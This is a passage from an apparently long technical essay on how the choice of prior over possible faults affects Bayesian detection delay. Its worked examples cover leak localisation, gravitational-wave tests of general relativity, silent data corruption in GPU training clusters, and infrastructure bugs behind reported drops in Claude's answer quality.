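provided the denominator is positive. Here α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. As with PM-CuSum's predictions, a poor match doesn't weaken the guarantee against false alarms.

In the hundred-sensor example, if sensor 37 has a prior weight of zero, only a chance fluctuation can trigger the alarm when that sensor fails. The first divergence is then 0.5, and the second is 1 for every remaining hypothesis, since each is wrong about sensor 37 and about one healthy sensor. The evidence for each hypothesis therefore falls by half a nat per step.

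All three microphones on the template can pick up the same leak, so a leak at a valve excluded from the prior may sound much like one at a neighbouring valve. If each reading gives 0.5 nats of evidence for the true leak over "healthy", and 0.1 nats for the true leak over a leak at the neighbouring valve, then the evidence for the neighbouring leak over "healthy" still grows by 0.4 nats per reading. The alarm takes about 25% longer than it would with the right hypothesis, and it identifies the wrong valve.

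Designers can give a possible fault zero prior weight without noticing. A component type with no recorded failures has an estimated failure rate of zero unless a prior keeps it positive, and a pipe joint missing from the list of 20 components has no hypothesis. The method used to locate a leak can also exclude places. In 2021, Tabella and colleagues tested a method that averages the positions of the sensors reporting a leak. That average always lies within the triangle formed by the sensors, but 14 of the 20 components lie outside it, and the method performed very badly for those components. Setting aside 1% of the prior weight for unlisted sources would lower the log prior of each listed component by only 0.01 nats.

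### Naming a few suspects

Naming the leaking component takes more evidence than raising an alarm, because the monitor must also rule out the other 19. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) bounds the delay for doing both, even if the fault models are somewhat wrong. For high thresholds, the delay is at most about the log threshold divided by the smallest of the relevant evidence rates, including those that separate one fault from another. All of these rates must be positive.

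The smallest rate can be very low when two valves are next to each other. If each reading from a leak at one valve gives only 0.02 nats of evidence against a leak at the other, it takes 115 readings, or more than a day, to reach odds of ten to one between them. A monitor can avoid this delay by reporting both valves as possible locations.

*Bayesian Fault Isolation in Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (Gorinevsky, 2011) tested this idea on simulated Boeing 747 flight data. The monitor predicts four acceleration and pitch measurements from two speeds, the angle of attack and the elevator setting. It learns the relationship from 200 normal observations, then receives one new observation in which one of the eight channels may be wrong.

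It compares three kinds of hypothesis: the observation is normal, a particular channel is faulty, or something unspecified is wrong. Every channel that is more probable than "something unspecified" joins the group of suspects. Gorinevsky simulated each fault 1,000 times. The table gives results for five of the eight channels:

| Faulty channel | Group contains it | Average group size | Single best guess is right |
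|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longitudinal speed | 99.6% | 2.5 | 14.2% |
| Longitudinal acceleration | 99.1% | 3.1 | 17.1% |
| Normal speed (at right angles to the flight path) | 100% | 3.2 | 72.7% |
| Elevator | 100% | 2.2 | 78.9% |
| Angle of attack | 99.4% | 2.6 | 90.2% |

Three channels chosen at random from eight would include the faulty one only 37.5% of the time, so the groups are informative. But the monitor also had to account for uncertainty in the learned relationship. A version that treated the relationship as exact included a faulty longitudinal speed in its group in only 5.8% of runs. With 200 training observations, some parts of the relationship are so uncertain that several channels could explain the same odd reading, and a monitor that ignores this uncertainty rules out the true fault too soon.

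The experiment uses large faults and single observations, so it measures accuracy, not delay. But an underwater vehicle that has already reached the template can check three nearby valves with little more effort than checking one, and oil keeps leaking while the monitor collects enough data to identify the faulty one.

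## Gravitational-wave tests: one shared deviation, separate deviations or a population

Physicists who test general relativity with gravitational waves need a prior over departures from the theory, but nobody has observed one, so they have no failure rates to draw on. Gravitational waves are tiny stretches of space produced, for example, when two black holes spiral together and merge. Each merger, or event, happens only once, so the delay is the number of events it would take to notice that the theory is wrong.

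### Deviation parameters

General relativity predicts the whole signal from the properties of the two objects, such as their masses and spins. To test the prediction, physicists let one part of it vary by a fraction δ, called the deviation parameter, and estimate δ from the data. For instance, a newly merged black hole vibrates, and the theory predicts how quickly the vibration fades. If δ for this damping time is 0.1, the vibration takes 10% longer to fade than predicted. The null hypothesis is that δ is zero in every event.

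A single event usually gives a poor measurement of δ. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports the latest tests by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detector collaborations. For one merger in May 2024, the 90% interval for the deviation in damping time ran from −34% to +34%. Even for the loudest event in the catalogue, it ran from −10% to +9%. Averaging 100 equally good measurements would make the uncertainty ten times smaller, but this helps only if the deviations are alike.

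Suppose each event has its own δ, measured with a standard error of σ, and the true δ is always σ/2, too small to detect in any one event. If physicists knew this in advance, each event would provide 0.125 nats of evidence, and 55 events would be enough to reach the threshold of 1,000 used for the hundred sensors.

### Three ways to combine events

In practice the size is unknown. Zimmerman, Haster and Chatziioannou (2019), in *On combining information from multiple gravitational wave sources*, work out what the usual ways of combining events assume. Let x be the estimate of δ from one event, and let the prior on δ be flat between −Δ and Δ, with Δ several times larger than σ. (Physicists usually quote the Bayes factor in favour of relativity. Here, as before, a positive logarithm favours the fault, which is now a deviation.)

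**One shared deviation.** All N events have the same δ, as under a pooled prior. Physicists multiply the likelihoods of the events and apply the prior once. If the estimates average x̄, then

log Bayes factor = Nx̄²/(2σ²) − log[2Δ√N / (σ√(2π))].

Assuming that all events share one deviation makes sense when the deviation comes from a constant of nature. If the particle that carries gravity had a mass, for example, that mass would be the same in every event.

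**An independent deviation for each event.** Every event has its own δ, and measuring one reveals nothing about the next. The Bayes factors of the events then multiply, so their logarithms add up:

log Bayes factor = (sum of x²/(2σ²) over all events) − N × log[2Δ / (σ√(2π))].

This is like a separate prior in which every stream is certainly faulty, each by its own unknown amount. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that it amounts to a theory of gravity with a new constant for every event.

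In the population model, each event's deviation δ comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown spread s. An estimate x then has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + s², because measurement error (σ) adds to the real differences between events (s). General relativity requires both μ and s to be zero. The model reduces to one shared deviation when s is zero and to independent deviations when s is very large.

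*Hierarchical test of general relativity with gravitational waves* (Isi, Chatziioannou and Farr, 2019) introduced the population version of these tests. It simulated 100 events under an invented theory that shifts one coefficient of the signal by 0.1. The shift also distorted the estimate of a second coefficient, upwards or downwards depending on the ratio of the two masses. These distortions averaged out to zero, so a search for a shared deviation in the second coefficient would find nothing. But the second coefficient's spread across events ruled out relativity at more than 99.99% credibility, while the mean of the first coefficient ruled it out at only 96%.

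### How multiplying Bayes factors can favour the wrong theory

Isi, Farr and Chatziioannou (2022), in *Comparing Bayes factors and hierarchical inference for testing general relativity*, show that multiplying Bayes factors can build up overwhelming evidence for relativity even though every event deviates from it. Take a true deviation of σ/2 and a flat prior with Δ = 5σ, which looks like a cautious choice because it leaves room for every plausible estimate. An average event then contributes as follows:

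1. Measurement noise alone makes x²/(2σ²) equal to half a nat on average.
2. The real deviation adds 0.125 nats.
3. The prior spreads its weight over a range of 10σ, most of which fits the estimate badly. This costs log(10/√(2π)), or 1.38 nats.
4. The total is 0.5 + 0.125 − 1.38 = −0.76 nats, which is evidence for relativity.

The prior for the next event is just as wide, so the same 1.38-nat penalty applies again. After 100 events the log Bayes factor is about −76 nats, or odds of roughly 10³³ to one in favour of the wrong theory, and more data increase those odds further.

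With a shared deviation, as with an unknown shift in a single stream, the penalty grows only as half the logarithm of N, and the width of the prior matters little:

| Prior half-width Δ | Shared deviation: events needed | Independent deviations: nats per event |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5σ | 80 | −0.76 |
| 10σ | 86 | −1.45 |
| 100σ | 105 | −3.75 |

If all events share one deviation, widening the prior tenfold raises the detection threshold by 2.3 nats. If each event has an independent deviation, the same widening instead subtracts 2.3 nats from the evidence gained per event. If that leaves a negative amount per event, no number of events is enough to detect a deviation.

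Real tests do use priors about as wide as the one in the last row. One test in *GWTC-5.0* allows most coefficients to deviate by up to 20 in either direction, although data from the first detected merger had already constrained one such coefficient to within about 0.2. That test no longer multiplies Bayes factors, so its wide prior does no harm.

Isi and colleagues calculate that with Δ = 5σ, the product favours the right theory only if the deviation exceeds about 1.3σ. A deviation that large is already marginally visible in a single event, so there is little need to combine events.

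### Simulated catalogues

They compared the methods on three kinds of simulated population. In the first, all events had the same deviation. In the second, the deviations varied around zero. In the third, which they call the fencepost model, each deviation was +σ/2 or −σ/2 with equal probability. The fencepost model tests robustness, because no normal distribution matches it.

The population method eventually yielded evidence against relativity in all three cases. A common deviation of 0.8σ took about three events to detect at one standard error, and one of 0.1σ took about 100. A spread is much harder to detect than a common shift because the number of events needed grows with the fourth power of σ/s instead of the second, where s is the size of the spread or shift. By the paper's formula, a spread of 0.1σ would take about 20,000 events to reach even one standard error.

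For the fencepost model, the population method left relativity with little credibility after a few hundred events, whereas the product of Bayes factors, with Δ = 5σ, soon very strongly favored relativity.

These simulations measure credibility, not the time to an alarm. The next table gives approximate numbers of events for a Bayes factor of 1,000, calculated from the expected growth of the evidence:

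| Prior on the deviations | σ/2 in every event | +σ/2 or −σ/2 at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| True distribution known in advance | 55 | 510 |
| Shared, flat with Δ = 5σ | 80 | never |
| Independent, flat with Δ = 5σ | never | never |
| Independent, normal with spread σ/2 | 510 | 510 |
| Population with unknown mean and spread | 80 | 850 |

"Never" means that only a chance fluctuation could trigger the alarm. The shared prior fails in the last column because the positive and negative deviations cancel, but it loses only 3 nats over 100 events.

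### Is a fixed prior always unreliable?

The fourth row of the table is a counterexample to Isi and colleagues' conclusion that Bayes factors are unreliable whenever the prior does not adapt to the observations. Its prior is fixed and treats the deviations as independent, yet the evidence grows in the right direction, by 0.013 nats per event. The evidence grows slowly when all the deviations are equal, because the prior does not use the fact that they have the same sign.

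For a true deviation of σ/2, evidence under a fixed normal prior favours a deviation on average only if the prior's spread is below about 0.77σ, or one and a half times the true size. A prior that is too narrow only delays detection, which would take about 5,700 events with a spread of σ/10. In the single stream, by contrast, a prior that was too wide did less damage than one that was too narrow.

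The paper acknowledges that the true distribution of deviations is always an optimal fixed prior, but physicists don't know that distribution. The claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about Bayes factors. It is still sound practical advice, because a prior twice as wide as it should be already gives the wrong answer, and choosing a safe width requires knowing roughly how large the deviations are.

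### A Bayes factor for the population model

The obvious remedy is to keep the Bayes factor but compute it for the population model as a whole. Zimmerman and colleagues had already derived the formula in 2019. With f(x; m, v) for the normal density with mean m and variance v, it is

**Bayes factor = average over the prior on μ and s of the product, over all events, of f(x; μ, σ² + s²) / f(x; 0, σ²).**

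The difference comes from the order of averaging and multiplying. Separate Bayes factors are each averaged over δ before they are multiplied, so the penalty for the prior's full width applies to every event. Here the multiplication comes first, followed by a single average over μ and s for the whole catalogue.

The drawback is that this model needs a prior for μ and s, called a hyperprior. The last row of the table uses the one from the 2022 simulations, which gives both parameters normal priors with a standard deviation of σ and restricts s to positive values. Making both priors ten times wider removes 4.6 nats of evidence. Detection then takes nearly 40 more events if all deviations are equal, and about 360 more if they have random signs, because evidence for a spread accumulates slowly. With an infinitely wide hyperprior, the test would never raise an alarm, for the same reason as in a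 single stream.

Isi and colleagues concede that adding levels to the model cannot remove this dependence on the prior. They recommend looking at the probability distribution of μ and s itself, which depends less on the hyperprior once there are enough events. This is reasonable for describing a deviation, but it lacks the Bayes factor's guarantee against false alarms. If physicists check after every new event whether zero lies inside the 90% region, zero will eventually fall outside it by chance.

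### Deviations in only some of the events

The population model assumes that all events come from one normal distribution. It fits poorly if most mergers obey relativity and a few involve some exotic object. Chandra and Calderón Bustillo (2026), in *Testing General Relativity with GWTC-4.0 through mixture models*, let an unknown fraction p of the events deviate, with all values of p equally likely at first. Each event contributes the factor

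(1 − p) + p × (Bayes factor of that event),

which has the same form as the factor for a stream or a ZIP code. This is the hierarchical prior of the hundred sensors, applied to mergers.

They tested ten coefficients of the signal on events up to January 2024. The data favoured relativity over the mixture by factors of 8 to 18, over a shared deviation by about 35 to 900, and over the population model by 3 to 20,000. They infer from this that the data require the mixture's extra flexibility. But with N events, the data can never favour relativity over the mixture by a factor of more than N + 1, however well relativity fits, because values of p close to zero are almost indistinguishable from relativity. The modest factors largely reflect that ceiling, so they are not evidence that some events deviate.

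Their estimate of the mixture's speed is also too optimistic. They calculate that about five deviating events in a catalogue of 50 would be enough, even if each favoured a deviation by only two to one. With p = 0.1, such an event contributes a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. Five of them contribute about half a nat, while Chandra and Calderón Bustillo require 3.3, and the other 45 events will usually reduce that total. The mixture works well for a few large deviations but poorly for faint ones in every event, because it still uses Bayes factors with a wide prior for the individual events. For the deviation of σ/2 and Δ = 5σ, a rough calculation suggests that it would need thousands of events.

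### What the latest catalogue found

*GWTC-5.0* covers 168 events up to January 2025. It uses the population model for its tests of how the objects spiral together and for its main test of how the final black hole vibrates. For comparison, it reports results for a shared deviation. Overall, the collaborations find no evidence against general relativity.

All the coefficients that describe the spiralling phase agree with the theory at the 90% level. The vibrations of the final black hole fit less well. The test of these vibrations uses 31 events and estimates deviations in frequency and damping time together, with a method from *Multidimensional hierarchical tests of general relativity with gravitational waves* (2024). If all events share one deviation, the vibrations last 7% longer than predicted (90% interval: 2% to 13%). Under the population model, the mean deviation is 9% (3% to 16%),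 and the spread is below 10%.

Relativity lies on the edge of the 98.1% credible region for a shared deviation. For the population model, in which relativity requires both means and both spreads to be zero, the figure is 92.5%. If the distribution is roughly normal, 98.1% in two dimensions means the best-fitting deviation fits better than relativity by about 4 nats, before any penalty for the prior. This is well short of the 6.9 nats needed to raise an alarm in the examples.

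The discrepancy has not grown steadily with more data. *GWTC-4.0* (2026) reports that the figure for a shared deviation rose from 93.8% to 98.6% between the two previous catalogues. The latest figure is slightly lower. The results also depend heavily on which events happen to be in the catalogue. *Catalog variance of testing general relativity with gravitational-wave data* (2023) warns that this effect can exclude relativity with high credibility even if it is true. When the collaborations resampled their events 1,000 times, the 90% range for the population figure extended down to about 72%. Leaving out the loudest event raised the figure for a shared deviation to 99.0%.

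The results also depend on the assumed masses and spins of the black holes. When the collaborations replaced their standard prior on these properties with a more realistic one, the population figure fell to 67.8% and the shared-deviation figure rose to 99.7%. They also expect that correcting for how events were selected would reduce the discrepancy, because longer-lasting vibrations are easier to detect and so more likely to be included in the test.

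Small errors in the predicted signals can also produce a false deviation, because they can add up across events just as a real deviation would. In *Testing general relativity with gravitational-wave catalogs*, Moore, Finch and colleagues (2021) estimate that 10 to 30 loud events could be enough in the worst case. None of the three priors prevents this, since a common error in the predictions looks the same as a common departure from general relativity.

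One test in *GWTC-5.0* still multiplies Bayes factors, to check whether the waves stretch space in patterns (polarisations) that relativity doesn't allow. The test rules out waves made up entirely of one such pattern, the scalar type, by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. For mixtures of permitted and forbidden patterns, it gives each event its own independent proportions, with a fixed prior, so the 2022 criticism applies and a faint forbidden component could easily count as evidence for relativity. But for one such mixture, the product favours the forbidden patterns by about eight to one. The collaborations call this inconclusive, because irregular detector noise can also favour the more flexible hypothesis.

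## Faulty chips and servers behind AI systems

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns wrong results without any error signal and the software continues to use them. The defect is usually in one chip among thousands, so the monitor has to find an extremely sparse fault. Operators can make this fault easier to notice by running the same calculation on another machine and comparing the results.

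*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described ordinary processors at Facebook that corrupted data without reporting an error. Engineers could take months to trace these errors. AI chips have made the problem more common. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one faulty device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. Factory tests miss many of these chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* reports that at least ten times as many defective chips reach data centres as the industry's published targets allow.

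### Rates during training

Training a large language model uses thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for weeks or months. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so one faulty GPU can corrupt the work of all the others.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites early figures from Google and Meta. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. In a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. If each server held eight GPUs, that is roughly one per 1.5 million GPU-hours.

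ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, searched for corruption continuously instead of waiting for a job to fail. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so counts based on interruptions probably miss most corruption.

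### Why the training loss is a slow alarm

Engineers normally watch the loss, a single number that measures how badly a model predicts its training data. Ma and colleagues tested how well the loss reveals corruption. They obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider's tests had found faulty, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference in the results had to come from corruption.

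The faults varied widely. On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while three servers made no errors in that test. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, even though the models' weights drifted apart. One server worked correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift. In a separate experiment that adapted an existing model to a reading test, however, a late spike in the loss on one server left the model with a score of 0%, compared with 91% on the healthy server.

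Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty server. In a large job, the fault would be even harder to detect from the loss, because training averages the adjustments computed by many copies of the model. The largest error in the experiment was 5.1% of the size of the correct adjustment. Averaged with the adjustments from 99 healthy copies, it would shrink to about 0.05%. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, likewise describes such overall signals as noisy and easily diluted across millions of operations.

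Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, measured the delays at ByteDance by deliberately corrupting values during training:

| What the monitor checks | Faults detected | Average delay in steps | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss | 16% | 127 | none |
| Size of the model's adjustments | 17% | 109 | none |
| Limits on values that guide the adjustments | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| Fingerprints from two copies of the job | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
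| Every intermediate value | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

The average delays presumably cover only the faults that each method caught, so the loss is a worse alarm than 127 steps suggests.

### Comparing machines that should agree

The fourth method in the table is SDCHunter, which ByteDance uses after something suspicious happens, such as a jump in the loss. A large job already contains many groups of machines that each train a copy of the same model on different data. SDCHunter works in two phases:

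1. It divides the groups into two halves, gives both halves the same data and replays fewer than 100 steps. It compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between the machines, which should match to the last bit. Engineers remove the group that differs, and training resumes within an hour.
2. It replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares them layer by layer until it finds the GPU that produced the first wrong value.

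If the two halves disagree and it is unclear which is right, a third copy on spare machines settles the question.

An exact comparison provides so much evidence that the prior hardly affects the detection delay. Suppose healthy machines disagree once in a billion comparisons and a faulty GPU causes a mismatch in 1% of them. A single mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of ten million, or 16.1 nats. Singling out one GPU among 10,000 takes 9.2 nats, which leaves just enough evidence (6.9 nats) to reach a Bayes factor of 1,000.

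The delay therefore depends mostly on how often the faulty chip makes a mistake. Among the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some failed in every replay and others in as few as one in 100 million. The average delay of three steps also holds only if the comparison is already running. In production, the comparison starts only after an anomaly, which may take much longer to appear.

Rare errors also make the faulty machine harder to find. Meta runs short training jobs on smaller and smaller groups of machines until it isolates the faulty one. With 10,000 machines and a fault that always appears, this takes about 14 halvings. But if the fault appears in only 10% of runs, a clean run on one half provides just 0.1 nats of evidence that the fault is in the other half. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 for a single halving would take 44 clean runs.

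Testing machines separately is no substitute. Meta's most thorough tests take 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet, so even a fault that they always catch would go unnoticed for about a month on average. A lighter set of tests, which runs alongside normal work, covers the fleet in days. At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, often because a chip failed only on particular calculations or input values. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation, too late for any test before deployment to catch. SDCHunter scored 100% on real faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparison appears to use the 40 faulty GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found.

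### Checking all the time

Aegis, the continuous monitor that Lei and colleagues built, runs checks that take little compute during training and repeats suspicious calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed production jobs by 0.86%. One check compares each machine's rounding error with that of its peers and issues a warning if the error is, for example, a million times their 90th percentile. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from a single GPU that offline tests could not confirm as faulty. Three came from the first phase of training, when unusual values are normal.

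Aegis missed at least one faulty GPU because the GPU corrupted a calculation that none of the checks covered, which amounts to giving that fault a prior weight of zero. One alarm turned out to come from a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

Comparing machines also fails when the same error occurs on all of them, such as a wrong value caused by a bug in shared software, because their fingerprints still match. Kulldorff's scan was similarly weak at detecting outbreaks that affected the whole county equally.

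Some methods limit the damage before anyone knows which chip is faulty. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) runs every operation twice, mostly in idle time, which reduces speed by 3% to 14%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that repeats only the latest training step when an update looks harmful. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in one part of the attention calculation did lasting damage. Its method recomputes that part and protects the rest with less overhead, for a slowdown of 1.7% to 6.8%.

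### Illustration: one faulty server in a hundred

When a model answers users, the operator usually has no second copy of the answer to compare with the first. The operator has to estimate quality from error rates, so the prior over possible faults again affects how quickly a fault is detected.

The following numbers are an illustration, not data from a real fleet. A hundred servers share the traffic equally, and each gives a wrong answer to 5% of requests. A fault then raises one server's error rate to 15%, which moves the overall rate from 5% to 5.1%. If an error rate rises from p to q, each request supplies on average

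q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] nats.

A monitor that tracks only the overall rate gains an average of about 0.0000105 nats of evidence per request, so it needs about 660,000 requests to reach a Bayes factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Tracking the faulty server separately yields an average of 0.070 nats per request to that server. A monitor that allows any one of the hundred servers to be faulty needs 4.6 nats more, 11.5 in all, but reaches that total after only 164 requests to the faulty server. The whole fleet handles about 16,400 requests in that time, a fortieth of the number the overall test requires. With 10,000 servers, the overall test would need about 6.6 billion requests and the test by server about 2.3 million.

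### Three faults in Claude's answers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic published a postmortem in September that traced the problem to three overlapping faults. The table combines the account in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) with the company's incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025):

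| Fault | Requests affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, up to 16% of requests in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet |
| A compiler bug affected how the model chose its next word fragment | Haiku 3.5 | almost two weeks |

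The routing fault lasted 30 days. Anthropic opened a public incident in the first days of September, about four weeks after the fault began, and announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes. User reports led the company to the faults, which its internal checks had missed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

Anthropic said that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which led to "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The company promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places, which suggests that the existing ones were too coarse and covered too little of the system.

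The routing fault probably became easier to notice as it grew. It affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then spread from 29 August. With the error rates from the illustration, an overall test needs 660,000 requests if the fault affects 1% of traffic, but about 2,800 if it affects 16%.

Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (checks of small pieces of software against known answers) and the reliance on more evaluations instead. His objection is strong for the compiler bug, because a calculation with a known result can expose such a fault in a few runs, as bitwise comparison does in training, whereas an evaluation has to detect a slight drop in average quality.

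### Faults that don't follow the server

A later episode had nothing to do with faulty machines. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code, and related products:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
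- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at programming.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop with the short-answer instruction. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, reaching a Bayes factor of 1,000 would take about 2,500 tasks.

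OpenAI's Codex team also looked for a single large cause of the reported decline in its programming tool and found none. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the reports to a combination of changes in behaviour and several smaller problems. Such faults can also be hard to see in published availability figures. When OpenAI reported degraded performance of a model in October 2026, its status page showed availability figures aggregated across all customer tiers, models and error types, with a warning that individual customers' experience might differ.

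### Choosing how to divide the data

A monitor that groups requests by server can miss a fault that isn't confined to particular servers. In the illustration, suppose the fault affects one of ten software versions, each of which handles a tenth of the requests on every server. That version's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, which raises every server's rate from 5% to 6%. If the monitor tests for one server with a rate of 15%, its evidence for a fault then falls on average, because 6% is much closer to 5% than to 15%.

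| Fault hypotheses in the prior | One faulty server in 100 | One faulty version in 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Higher overall error rate | 660,000 | 7,000 |
| Any one server | 16,400 | never |
| Any one version | never | 1,300 |
| All of these, with a third of the weight for each row | 18,000 | 1,500 |

The figures are total requests. The first row assumes that the designer knows how far the overall rate will rise.

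Covering all three possibilities adds 1.1 nats to the evidence needed, or about 16 more requests to the faulty server or version. Even a hundred equally weighted ways of dividing the data would add only 4.6 nats, or 66 requests. An engineer who looks at the data first and then picks the most suspicious division has searched all the others too, and should require the same extra evidence.

Detecting a fault takes much more traffic when divisions are combined, mainly because each combination receives so little of it. With 100 servers, ten versions and 100 types of request, there are 100,000 combinations. Singling one out takes 11.5 nats of evidence, so the monitor needs 262 requests with that combination. If traffic is evenly spread, the fleet has to handle 26 million requests to get that many.

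The monitor can also group requests only by details that its logs record. An operator who doesn't store which machine handled a request can't test for a faulty server. When several machines produce each answer together, the log may identify only the group. Finding the bug in idle sessions would have required a record of how long each session had paused, which a designer might not think to include. The figure of 164 requests in the illustration also depends on a reliable grade for each request, and users don't mark every wrong answer.
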